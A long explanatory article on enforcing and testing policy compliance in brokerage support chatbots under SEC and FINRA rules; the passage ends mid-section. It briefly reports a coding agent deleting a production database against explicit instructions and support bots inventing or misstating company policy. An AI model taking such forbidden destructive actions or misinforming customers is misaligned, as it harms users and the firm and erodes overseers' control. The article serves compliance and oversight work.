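# Policy compliance in customer-support chatbots: enforcing company, SEC and FINRA rules and testing adherence

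## What a compliance guarantee for a support chatbot could mean

A customer-support chatbot is a program that answers customers in ordinary written language and, increasingly, acts on their accounts, for example by looking up a balance, refunding a fee or resetting a password. Newer chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company is answerable for what the chatbot writes and does, so it wants the chatbot to follow a policy. A policy is the set of written rules, from the company or a regulator, that replies and actions must satisfy. For a US brokerage, the main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own supervisory body. A violation is a reply, omission or action that breaks a rule stated in the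 policy.

Engineers, vendors and lawyers mean different things by guaranteeing compliance. Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control* that the word "policy" is similarly ambiguous. Security engineers use it for a formal access rule, application developers use it for a constraint on the order of steps, and AI researchers may use it for a norm as loose as "do not flatter the user". Judging a promise of compliance therefore requires knowing which part of the chatbot it covers.

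### The parts of a support chatbot

A language model writes its reply word by word (strictly, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). From all the text so far the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If x is the text the model received and w₁ … wₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of that exact reply is

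P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The chatbot can therefore answer the same question compliantly one time and break a rule the next, even if nothing in the system has changed. Without retraining the model, a firm can shift these probabilities by choosing what goes into x.

Part of x is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the firm gives the model before the customer writes. *Customer support agent*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an example system prompt for an invented car insurer. The prompt contains a name and role for the chatbot, facts about the products, sample conversations and a list of prohibited actions, including making promises without authority. When the firm's documents are too long to include whole, the software searches them for each question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt,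 which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval gives the model the right text but does not guarantee that the reply will agree with it.

To get current information, such as an account balance, the model needs to make a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. In Anthropic's example, the model writes the name of a quoting tool along with the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, and an ordinary program computes the premium and returns it. A chatbot that can make tool calls as well as write replies is an agent. The model only produces text, so a separate program carries out any action it requests, such as moving money, and can reject the request.

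A guardrail, in the strict sense, is any check outside the main model that can block or change a reply or a tool call. It may be three lines of code that compare a number with a limit, or a second language model that reads the draft. Vendors use the word more loosely. Anthropic's guide and the prompting guide from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice agents, both use "guardrails" for a block of text inside the prompt. Such text is a request to the model, with no guarantee that the model will comply. Baracaldo calls relying on it "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites, as one example, a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing.

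### An invented brokerage and its five rules

Suppose a retail brokerage, one that serves individual investors, runs a support chatbot that handles 50,000 conversations a month. The chatbot can read accounts, refund fees and hand a conversation to an employee. Its policy includes these rules:

- R1: verify the customer's identity before discussing an account.
- R2: refund at most $50 in fees without a human.
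- R3: recommend no security (a stock, bond, fund share or similar investment).
- R4: state the risks whenever describing the benefits of margin (borrowing from the broker to buy securities) or options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price).
- R5: pass every complaint to a human.

Real deployments have similar rules. ElevenLabs' sample prompt forbids revealing sensitive account information without proper verification and issuing refunds above $500 without a supervisor's approval.

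Customer-service agents violate their policies either by taking a forbidden action or by leaving out a required step (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *PolicyGuide*). R2 and R3 forbid actions, while R4 and R5 require them. A chatbot can break R5 by continuing a polite conversation with an angry customer, and a reviewer would find no offending sentence in the transcript. R1 concerns order, since the same account summary is fine after the identity check but a violation before it. The rules also differ in precision. R2 contains a number, but R3 depends on what counts as recommending, and it is unclear whether "many customers your age hold this index fund" qualifies.

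The violation rate is the share of conversations that contain at least one violation. At the brokerage's volume, even a rate of 0.1% means 50 such conversations a month. Anthropic's guide suggests that developers aim for an escalation accuracy of 95% or higher, meaning that the chatbot hands over at least that share of the conversations that need a human. If one conversation in fifty contains a complaint, the brokerage receives 1,000 complaints a month, and a chatbot that just meets the target fails to pass on 50 of them. That may be decent customer service, but R5 requires the chatbot to pass on every complaint.

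A chatbot could also obey all five rules by sending every customer straight to an employee, so any compliance figure needs a figure for usefulness beside it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) use the "safe success rate" as their main measure. This is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while also satisfying the safety rule.

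### What happened to firms whose chatbots went wrong

In the best-known legal case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within the week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its employees later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

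British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the resulting small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada had a duty to customers to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and had not done so. He also held that customers did not have to check one page of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

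The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot's reply came almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so a scripted system may well have produced it. The legal reasoning does not depend on the technology, because Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page.

The Cursor incident of April 2025 involved a generative model but no court. Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. Its users were logged out when they switched between devices, and those who wrote to support received an email from "Sam" saying this was expected. eWeek reported that the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". No such policy existed, and Sam was a bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users announced on public forums that they were cancelling. The co-founder Michael Truell then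 acknowledged an incorrect reply from a "front-line AI support bot", apologised, and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. Because Cursor's bot invented a policy rather than contradicting a written one, as Air Canada's chatbot had, checking its reply for contradictions with the company's documents might not have caught the error.

A case from 2026 comes close to R1. Instagram, which Meta owns, had an AI-assisted support tool that could email password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts. In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said the system had failed to check whether the email address a person supplied was the one on file for the account. Outsiders could have links to other people's accounts sent to themselves, and could log in wherever the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The entry in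 the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to repair the check before any relaunch. Meta said the AI tool itself "functioned as intended" and the bug was in a separate piece of code.

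Courts have reached different conclusions about liability for false statements written by AI. A court in Hangzhou held that a developer was not bound by its general-purpose chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). A German court held Google liable for false AI-written search summaries (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). *Moffatt* is a closer guide for the brokerage, because neither of these cases involved a support chatbot misdescribing its own company's terms.

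### Four things people call a guarantee

In the strictest sense, a guarantee means that the system is built so that it cannot produce the violation. For R2, the program that pays refunds can reject every tool call above the limit unless a human has approved it, whatever the customer typed and whichever tokens the model sampled. Baracaldo calls such mechanisms "hard" enforcement because they are deterministic, and contrasts them with "soft" enforcement, which relies on a machine-learning model and may fail on any given occasion. Restricting the chatbot to approved replies would give the same guarantee for R3, provided that none of them recommends a security. These guarantees hold only if the code that is actually running is correct. Meta's system made an error in comparing two email addresses, which is about as simple as a hard check gets.

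A mathematical proof gives a different kind of assurance, and it always concerns a formal version of the rule. If we write the agent's actions in a conversation as a sequence a₁, …, aₙ, R1 becomes the condition that, for every i, if aᵢ reveals account data, some earlier action aⱼ, with j < i, is a successful identity check. We can prove that a program allows only sequences with this property, but the proof does not show that the property captures what the firm meant. For example, if someone formalises R2 as "each refund is at most $50", a program proven to satisfy that formula could still give a customer two $40 refunds in one conversation, for a total of $80.

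*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper, applies this approach to customer-service rules that, in its words, "prompts alone enforce unreliably".

The runtime guarantees of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and similar systems can be strong, but they depend on someone supplying the correct formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states this condition and adds that existing approaches typically use a language model to translate the policy from ordinary language, without validating its output. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a proof about a mistranslated rule does not show that the chatbot follows the original rule.

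A statistical guarantee allows some violations but limits their rate, typically in the form "with 95% confidence, the violation rate is below 0.1%". Dantas and colleagues suggest stating rules for agents in this way, as a probability of violation below some small number ε, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. A firm can seek such a bound for any chatbot, even one restrained only by a system prompt, because it needs only a sample of conversations and a reliable way to grade them. For R3 and R4, which depend on the meaning of free text, this is often the best guarantee available. However, a bound of 0.1% would still allow violations in 50 of the brokerage's conversations a month, and it does not distinguish 50 missing risk statements from 50 accounts discussed with strangers. It also covers only conversations like those in the sample, which may include few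 customers who try to trick the chatbot.

To lawyers and compliance officers, a guarantee usually means instead that the firm can show reasonable supervision. This is a claim about the firm's conduct, so the number of violations in a month does not determine whether it is true. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, wrote in its Notice to Members 99-45 (1999) that a supervisory system "cannot guarantee firm-wide compliance with all laws and regulations", and asked for one reasonably designed to achieve it. Under the notice, a firm could use software designed by someone else but had to determine for itself that the software was suitable, which might include monitoring whether it worked as designed. The notice also distinguishes compliance guidelines, which set out the rules, from supervisory procedures, which set out who checks that people follow them, how, and what happens when they do not. By that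 distinction, R1 to R5 are only guidelines, even when pasted into a system prompt. The brokerage would also need records of who tested the chatbot, who reads its conversations and what they did about the violations they found.

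## SEC and FINRA rules that apply to chatbot replies

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has a separate rulebook for chatbots. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), FINRA reminded brokerages that its rules are technologically neutral, so they apply to text from a language model just as they apply to text from an employee, whether the firm built the model or bought it from a vendor. The most relevant are Rule 2210, which governs what a firm may write to investors and who must check it, and Rule 3110, which requires the firm to supervise its business. The SEC adds a standard of conduct for investment recommendations and has separate rules for investment advisers (firms that charge for advice).

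### Three categories of message

FINRA's rule *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies every written message to investors into one of three categories, depending on who receives it. A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, with or without an account, so someone without an account who tries the chatbot on the brokerage's public website counts as one. Institutional investors include banks, insurers, government bodies, other brokerages, registered investment advisers, larger employee benefit plans, and any person with total assets of at least $50 million.

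| Category | Who receives it | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before first use, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Supervise and review it under Rule 3110, in general without approval before sending |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Follow written procedures for review by a principal, who need not see every message before use |

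A principal is someone at the brokerage whom FINRA has registered to supervise and, where the rules require it, approve communications. The main exception to approval before use is for retail communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. Posts on interactive online forums also don't need prior approval. The firm must still supervise both kinds of message the way it supervises correspondence.

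Suppose the invented brokerage's chatbot answers "How does margin work?" with a stored text that 3,000 customers receive in a month. The text ends by inviting them to apply for a margin account. This is a retail communication that promotes a service, so a principal must approve it before any customer sees it. If the brokerage removed the invitation and kept only the facts, the text might fall under the exception. FINRA treats a message that only explains facts about an individual retirement account as non-promotional in its frequently asked questions on Rule 2210.

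If one customer asks about a $35 charge and the chatbot explains and refunds it, the reply is correspondence because it has a single recipient. Nobody has to approve it in advance, but the firm's procedures for reviewing correspondence must cover it.

Institutional communications are rarer at a retail brokerage. An employee of an investment adviser that places its clients' trades there might ask how the platform divides a large order among several accounts. The reply is institutional unless the brokerage has reason to believe that the adviser will pass it on to retail clients. According to FINRA, the mere possibility of forwarding is not such a reason, but a firm must follow up on any red flags. The brokerage would also need to put this service behind a login to identify who is asking, because a reply on a page open to everyone is not available "only" to institutional investors.

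At 50,000 conversations a month, an answer needs to come up in only about one conversation in 2,000 to cross the 25-recipient threshold. Recipients are easy to count when the chatbot sends a stored text, but harder to count when a language model writes the replies, because it may word its explanation of margin differently for each of the 3,000 customers. If each reply is a separate communication, it has one recipient and counts as correspondence. If all the replies are a single communication, it is a retail communication that no principal has approved. The definitions in Rule 2210 do not settle how much the wording may vary within a single communication. In answer B.4, on chatbots, FINRA wrote only that chatbot messages can belong to any of the three categories, depending on their nature and number of recipients.

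The cautious course is to treat the answer to any common question about a product as a retail communication. A principal cannot approve a sentence the model has not yet written, so in practice the chatbot would answer those questions with stored text that a principal has already approved.

### The content standards

The category determines who checks a message and when. The general content standards are the same for all three:

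- The message must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. It may not leave out a material fact if the omission would make it misleading.
- It may contain no "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim.
- It must treat risks and potential benefits in a balanced way.
- Information may go into a footnote or legend only if the reader will still understand it there.
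- The explanation must suit the audience.
- It may not predict investment performance or imply that past performance will recur, with a few exceptions.

The brokerage's rule R4, on stating the risks of margin and options, comes from the standard on balance, but that standard covers more than those two risks. A chatbot that praised a bond fund's yield without mentioning that the fund can lose value would obey R4 but breach Rule 2210. A small link marked "risks" beneath an enthusiastic paragraph might fail the standard on footnotes. Options also have their own rule, Rule 2220, which FINRA's overview, *Communications with the Public*, lists alongside Rule 2210.

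A language model could easily break some of the more specific standards. A firm may not describe returns as tax-free when the tax is only deferred, so the chatbot must not say that savings in a traditional retirement account "grow tax-free". If a retail communication compares two investments, it must disclose every material difference between them, including costs, liquidity and tax treatment. A quick answer to "Should I care whether it's an ETF or a mutual fund?" could leave one out. Retail communications and correspondence must also show the firm's name prominently, which matters if the chatbot has its own name and personality.

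The ban on predictions used to have three exceptions, for hypothetical examples that illustrate a mathematical principle, some investment analysis tools, and price targets in analysts' research reports. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC approved a fourth in October 2026, for projected performance and targeted returns. A firm that uses it must have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its audience. The firm must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations behind the figure and keep a record of its source. FINRA (2026) added the record-keeping requirement when it amended the proposal in June.

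NASAA, the association of state regulators, had wanted stricter rules. It argued that firms should have to design their procedures so that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise and resources to understand them, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. It also wanted to let firms send retail investors projections only when making a recommendation. FINRA did say that projections should go only to investors able to evaluate them, and that the exception would generally not cover messages to the general retail public.

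The brokerage's chatbot serves that same public, so it should keep refusing to forecast returns. The risk is greatest with retrieved documents, since the model may repeat a target return from a fund sponsor's brochure without checking it. Almazora notes that FINRA would not generally expect a firm to verify every assumption behind a third party's projection, but would expect it to evaluate the source, assess whether the available information supports the figure, and confirm that the presentation meets the content standards.

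### Supervision under Rule 3110

Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's rules. FINRA applied this requirement to chatbots in answer B.4, dated May 2024. The firm must establish, maintain and enforce written procedures for reviewing its incoming and outgoing correspondence about its securities business. The procedures must suit the firm's business, size, structure and customers.

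The review covers what customers write as well as what the chatbot replies. FINRA says in a footnote that the procedures must properly identify and handle customer complaints, instructions, and funds and securities. Rule 3110 separately requires procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint, and the brokerage's rule R5 is based on this requirement. If a customer types "your app froze and I lost $2,000" and the chatbot replies with instructions for restarting the app, the firm may have received a complaint that no employee knows about.

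A firm may send correspondence without reading all of it first, but it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to check that staff follow them. These requirements are a little awkward to apply to a chatbot because the rule concerns the supervision of people. The sensible reading is that the training is for the people who write the system prompt, maintain the documents and review the conversations.

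The supplementary material to Rule 3110 requires the record of a review to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Merely opening a message does not count as a review. A supervisor may delegate some of the reading to people who are not registered with FINRA but remains responsible for it, and presumably the same applies to reading delegated to software.

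### When a reply becomes a recommendation

In another footnote to answer B.4, FINRA notes that Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's standard of conduct for brokerages, applies when a brokerage uses AI to recommend a securities transaction or an investment strategy involving securities to a retail customer. This includes recommending a type of account.

Regulation Best Interest requires the brokerage to act in the customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation, without placing its own interest ahead of the customer's. The firm must disclose the material facts about the relationship and its conflicts of interest, and have procedures for dealing with those conflicts. It must also use reasonable diligence, care and skill, which includes having a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation suits the customer's age, other investments, finances, tax status, goals, time horizon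 and tolerance for risk. A support chatbot that can look up balances and refund fees will have few of these facts, so even if it recommended a suitable fund, the brokerage would struggle to show that it had a reasonable basis for the recommendation.

The regulation does not define "recommendation". When the SEC adopted it in 2019, it said that whether a message is a recommendation depends on the facts and circumstances, including whether the message could reasonably be viewed as a call to action and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. For example, "many customers your age hold this index fund" is risky because it names a security and refers to the customer's own age. Giving every customer the same definition of an index fund is much safer.

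The brokerage's rule R3 forbids the chatbot to recommend a security, but it still allows the reply "you'd be better off moving your old workplace pension into one of our retirement accounts", which names no security but recommends an account and possibly a strategy. If the brokerage wants R3 to prevent all recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, it has to widen the rule to cover accounts and strategies.

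### One bad message and a reasonable system

Rule 2210's content standards apply to each message, and the rule sets no permitted error rate. Rule 3110 requires the firm's supervisory system to be reasonably designed, and such a system can still miss some errors. A firm can therefore comply with Rule 3110 and still breach Rule 2210.

Suppose that in one month the chatbot handles 50,000 conversations and wrongly tells ten customers that they cannot lose more on margin than they deposited. Each of those ten replies breaches the content standards, even if the other conversations contain no errors. Whether the brokerage has also breached Rule 3110 depends on what its staff did. The firm may have complied if they tested the margin answers before release, found the error in a routine sample and corrected it within days. If they never read a transcript, the firm would have a supervision problem even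 in a month with no false replies.

A firm's knowledge makes only a limited difference under Rule 2210. The rule forbids a firm to circulate a communication that it "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of a material fact, but the sentence before that bans making false or misleading claims without this qualification. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, a proposal to revise the rule, FINRA (2026) also treats noncompliant communications and supervisory procedures that are not reasonably designed as separate failures, either of which could lead to enforcement action.

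Good supervision still helps a brokerage whose chatbot has sent a bad message, because FINRA's Sanction Guidelines list reasonable, properly implemented controls as a factor in setting penalties. But the brokerage cannot answer a customer's complaint about a false reply by citing a low violation rate.

### Regulatory Notice 26-14

The notice, which FINRA published on 9 July 2026, would drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which kinds of retail communication need approval in advance. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that the communications meet the content standards. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and says that the list is not exhaustive:

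1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepares the message, including anyone paid to contribute to it and anyone who endorses it;
3. whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes something the firm offers;
4. whether it promotes a product or service available through an affiliate or another third party;
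5. whether it seems tailored to a specific audience or person;
6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with particular products, services or methods.

Under these factors, the brokerage's margin text would probably still need a principal's approval, since margin is complex and the text promotes it. Instructions for downloading a tax form could go out without approval. The factor on qualifications is harder to apply because the preparer is a language model. FINRA suggests that firms may consider the qualifications and experience of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool. The factor on tailoring counts against chatbots in general, since most of their replies answer one person's question.

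A firm that stopped approving every retail communication in advance would have to train its staff, document the training, carry out surveillance and follow-up, and keep evidence of all this for FINRA to inspect. Firms could continue to have a principal approve everything. Retail research reports would still need a principal's review before use.

FINRA gives AI as one of its reasons for the change. Under the current rule, the kind of supervision a message needs depends on how widely it will circulate and whether it promotes anything, which is difficult to determine when software produces many messages quickly. Commenters had also told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal didn't fit with extensive use of AI to review communications. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. It suggests that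 firms set up risk management for problems such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates as if they were fact.

The content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for meeting them. But FINRA would delete several specific requirements for retail communications that recommend securities, such as disclosing whether the person who prepared the message has a financial interest in the security. It would rely on the general standards instead. Regulation Best Interest would still apply.

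FINRA also asks about the difficulty of supervising and keeping records of factual messages that a system generates automatically, such as account balances, order updates and margin notifications. Support chatbots send many messages of this sort. FINRA does not propose an exemption for them in the notice.

Much of the support for changing Rule 2210 came from the industry. Robinhood, Fidelity and the trade association SIFMA were among the many who wrote to FINRA about the rule in 2025, in response to its requests for comment. Commenters wanted closer alignment with the standards for investment advisers and clearer guidance on new ways of communicating. FINRA expects the proposal to save principals' time, especially at firms that send many retail communications. It concedes that oversight of some communications may decrease, but does not expect a material loss of investor protection.

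That expectation is open to doubt. NASAA objected that, under the projections exception, firms' own policies and procedures, as FINRA had framed them, did not protect retail investors enough. The same objection could apply to Notice 26-14. How well the proposal protected customers would depend on each firm's procedures and how seriously it carried out the surveillance. But the present rule offers little protection when a chatbot writes each reply afresh, because no principal has to approve the replies if they count as correspondence.

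The comment period ended on 11 September 2026. FINRA must file any amendment to Rule 2210 with the SEC, and it lists pending and approved filings in its quarterly regulatory policy agenda. Until an amendment takes effect, a principal must still approve the brokerage's margin text before use.

### Rules for investment advisers

Many brokerages are also registered as investment advisers, or have an affiliate that is. The marketing rule, Rule 206(4)-1 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, covers advisers' advertisements. An advertisement is, broadly, a communication to more than one person that offers securities-related advisory services to prospective clients or new ones to existing clients. Paid testimonials and endorsements also count. A reply to one client about a fee is therefore not usually an advertisement, but a standard description of the firm's managed portfolios is.

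When the SEC adopted the marketing rule in December 2020, it explained that the rule covers bulk emails and algorithm-based messages that are nominally addressed to one person but go to many. An adviser whose chatbot gives thousands of prospective clients much the same sales pitch would find it hard to argue that each was a private conversation.

The marketing rule's prohibitions resemble FINRA's content standards. An advertisement may not contain an untrue statement of a material fact, or describe potential benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks. The adviser also needs a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate every material statement of fact if the SEC demands it. If a chatbot writes that the firm "rebalances every portfolio daily", the firm should be able to produce the records. The rule does not require anyone to approve an advertisement before use.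 The SEC proposed such a review in 2019 but left it out of the final rule.

Supervision comes under Rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule, which requires an adviser to adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. As at a brokerage, a lack of procedures can itself be a violation. According to Almazora, in 2024 the SEC fined five advisory firms that had advertised hypothetical performance without adopting the policies the marketing rule requires on who should see it.

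A firm registered as both an investment adviser and a broker-dealer cannot assume that text its advisory side has approved is also fit for its brokerage customers. When the SEC approved the new exception for projections, it stated that disclosures that satisfy the marketing rule will not automatically satisfy FINRA Rule 2210.

### The SEC's current position on AI

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It would have required brokerages and advisers to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest in which their use of the technology put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. The rule could have covered a chatbot tuned to encourage frequent trading. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving Regulation Best Interest, the advisers' rules and the general bans on fraud to cover such a chatbot.

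The SEC's annual examination priorities show where its inspectors intend to look, but they are not rules, and the SEC does not treat them as a complete list. The priorities for fiscal 2027, which the SEC (2026) announced on 23 October, include supervision at brokerages, the protection of customer information, and "super intelligence and other advanced technologies". "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term, or "SI", instead. A compliance officer who searches the document only for "AI" could miss the relevant passages.

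Hunter cites the law firm Morrison Foerster's view that the previous year's priorities stressed what firms claimed about their own use of AI, while the new ones put more weight on how firms protect themselves against attacks that use AI, including faked voices and video. Examiners are therefore likely to ask the brokerage about R1, the identity check. They also plan to use AI tools themselves, and another law firm says they "may simply find more" as a result. The brokerage's chatbot handles 600,000 conversations a year, far more than a team of examiners could read without such tools.

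Recommendations also remain an exam priority. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that reviews under Regulation Best Interest will concentrate on advice about rollovers (moving retirement savings from one account to another) and account types, and on whether firms consider reasonable alternatives and weigh costs. Firms registered as both brokerages and advisers can expect questions about how they steer clients towards particular types of account. A support chatbot may be making a recommendation when it answers an ordinary question such as "Which account should I open?"

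## Turning rules into requirements that can be tested

Two compliance officers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the chatbot broke R3, because R3 does not define what counts as recommending a security. A tester or an engineer building a guardrail would have the same trouble. Before a firm can enforce or measure a rule, someone has to rewrite it as a requirement, a version precise enough that people who read the same conversation reach the same verdict.

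### The requirement format

The first step is to split the policy into single obligations. R4, for instance, covers both margin and options, which carry different risks, so it becomes two requirements. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* starts the same way when it translates policies into logic, with a numbered list of requirements. It then checks that every relevant sentence of the policy appears in some formal rule (coverage) and that every formal rule has a basis in the policy (faithfulness). Both checks are just as useful when a person does the rewriting.

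Each requirement then needs six entries. For R2, the refund limit, they might be:

| Entry | R2 as a requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model requests a fee refund |
| Required or forbidden | Forbidden: a refund that brings the customer's refunds without employee approval to more than $50 over 30 days |
| Evidence | The amount in the tool call, the account's refund history, any record of approval |
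| Severity | Moderate: the firm loses a little money and no customer suffers |
| Owner, who settles disputes | Head of customer service |
| Examples | Allowed: $50.00 with no earlier refund. Violations: $50.01; $40 a week after another $40 |

The original R2 did not specify a period for the $50 limit, so whoever fills in the second row has to ask the owner. Raising such questions is much of the purpose of the exercise.

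The trigger also determines the denominator of the violation rate. If the brokerage's chatbot fails to pass on 50 of 1,000 complaints in a month, it breaks R5 in 5% of the cases where R5 applies, but in only 0.1% of all 50,000 conversations. A requirement to do something also needs a deadline. Without one, testers can't tell whether a chatbot that passed on a complaint after six more messages obeyed R5.

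The examples should come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), which tests support agents that other AI systems build from a company's documents, uses pairs such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Many of its customers also come in pairs who open with the same message but have different circumstances and need different outcomes. An agent that guesses a default answer fails at least one customer in each pair. The benchmark includes a policy as a rule only if it determines an outcome that software can check, such as a refund or the team assigned to a ticket. This allows automatic scoring, but a brokerage that applied the same standard would have to leave out R3.

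A language model can write the first draft of the requirements. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used one to turn a fictional airline's policy into checklists. The policy comes from τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A second pass by a language model corrected omissions and invented content in roughly 5–10% of cases. Kang and colleagues also compared all 48 checklist items with the policy by hand, because they did not count agreement between the two passes as independent validation.

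### Sorting rules by the evidence that decides them

The evidence entry largely determines how a firm can enforce the requirement.

| Deciding evidence | Example | What a check must receive | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data and tool-call arguments | R2, refund limit | The amount and the refund history | Program code that rejects the call |
| Order of events | R1, identity check first | A log of earlier tool calls and their results | Program code that reads the log |
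| Exact wording | An approved margin text that must appear unaltered | The reply | Stored text, or a word-for-word comparison |
| Meaning | R3, no recommendations | The reply and the conversation before it | A fixed set of approved replies, or review by a second model or a person |
| Omission | R4, missing risk statement | The whole reply, and whatever created the duty | Code for the missing step, once something has recognised the trigger |

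Testing for an omission often takes two kinds of evidence. For R5, a log shows whether the chatbot handed the conversation to an employee, but a person or a model must recognise from its meaning that "your app froze and I lost $2,000" is a complaint. Code can force the handover only once the complaint has been recognised.

A check that receives too little evidence will make mistakes however good its software is. Suppose the model requests the same account lookup in two conversations, once after a successful identity check and once without any check. A guardrail that receives only the tool call has to treat both alike, so it is wrong in one of them. Kang and colleagues work out the cost. Let A be the tool call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies. Under squared error, even the best guardrail that receives only A does worse than the best one that receives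 both, by

E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

which is the average variation in p among histories that lead to the same call. If 90% of identical lookups follow a successful check and 10% do not, the extra error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A guardrail that must allow or block without the history would make the fewest mistakes by allowing every lookup, and so would catch none of the violations. One that can read the log would make no mistakes.

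This limitation affects most of the airline's policy. Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in it and classify only 14 as checkable from the tool call's arguments alone. Another 10 need just the result of an earlier lookup, which a program could read from a log. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue, such as whether the customer said yes to a summary of the booking. A few of these classifications are debatable, but Kang and colleagues' most cautious recount still leaves 26 requirements that can't be checked from the arguments alone.

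A firm can sometimes move a rule into a category that is easier to test by redesigning the chatbot. If customers confirm a booking by pressing a button, the software logs the click, and nobody has to decide whether "ok, I guess so" counts as confirmation. If the brokerage answers every question about margin with stored text, a test of that part of R4 only has to check the exact wording.

### Explaining an index fund or recommending one

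R3 is the hardest of the brokerage's rules to rewrite because the SEC deliberately left "recommendation" undefined in Regulation Best Interest. The firm therefore has to set its own limit on what the chatbot can say, preferably one slightly stricter than the legal one.

The chatbot can say that an index fund holds the investments in a published index and rises and falls with it, because the SEC generally treats explanations of basic investment concepts, such as diversification, as education. The explanation is no longer just education if, alone or in combination with other messages, it recommends a particular security or strategy. The chatbot could therefore break R3 by adding "and ours is a good one" two replies later.

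The following four replies are closer to the line.

"Many customers your age hold this index fund" is a violation because it names a fund and uses the customer's age, even though it doesn't tell the customer to buy it.

**"You're 30, so a fund that tracks the whole market would make sense for you."** This reply is harder to classify because it names no fund. In its suitability guidance, FINRA does not generally count a suggestion to invest in "equity" as an investment strategy, but it does count a suggestion to invest in a narrower type, such as high-dividend companies. Suggesting a fund that tracks the whole market could arguably fit either category. The brokerage should forbid the reply because it tailors the suggestion to one customer's circumstances.

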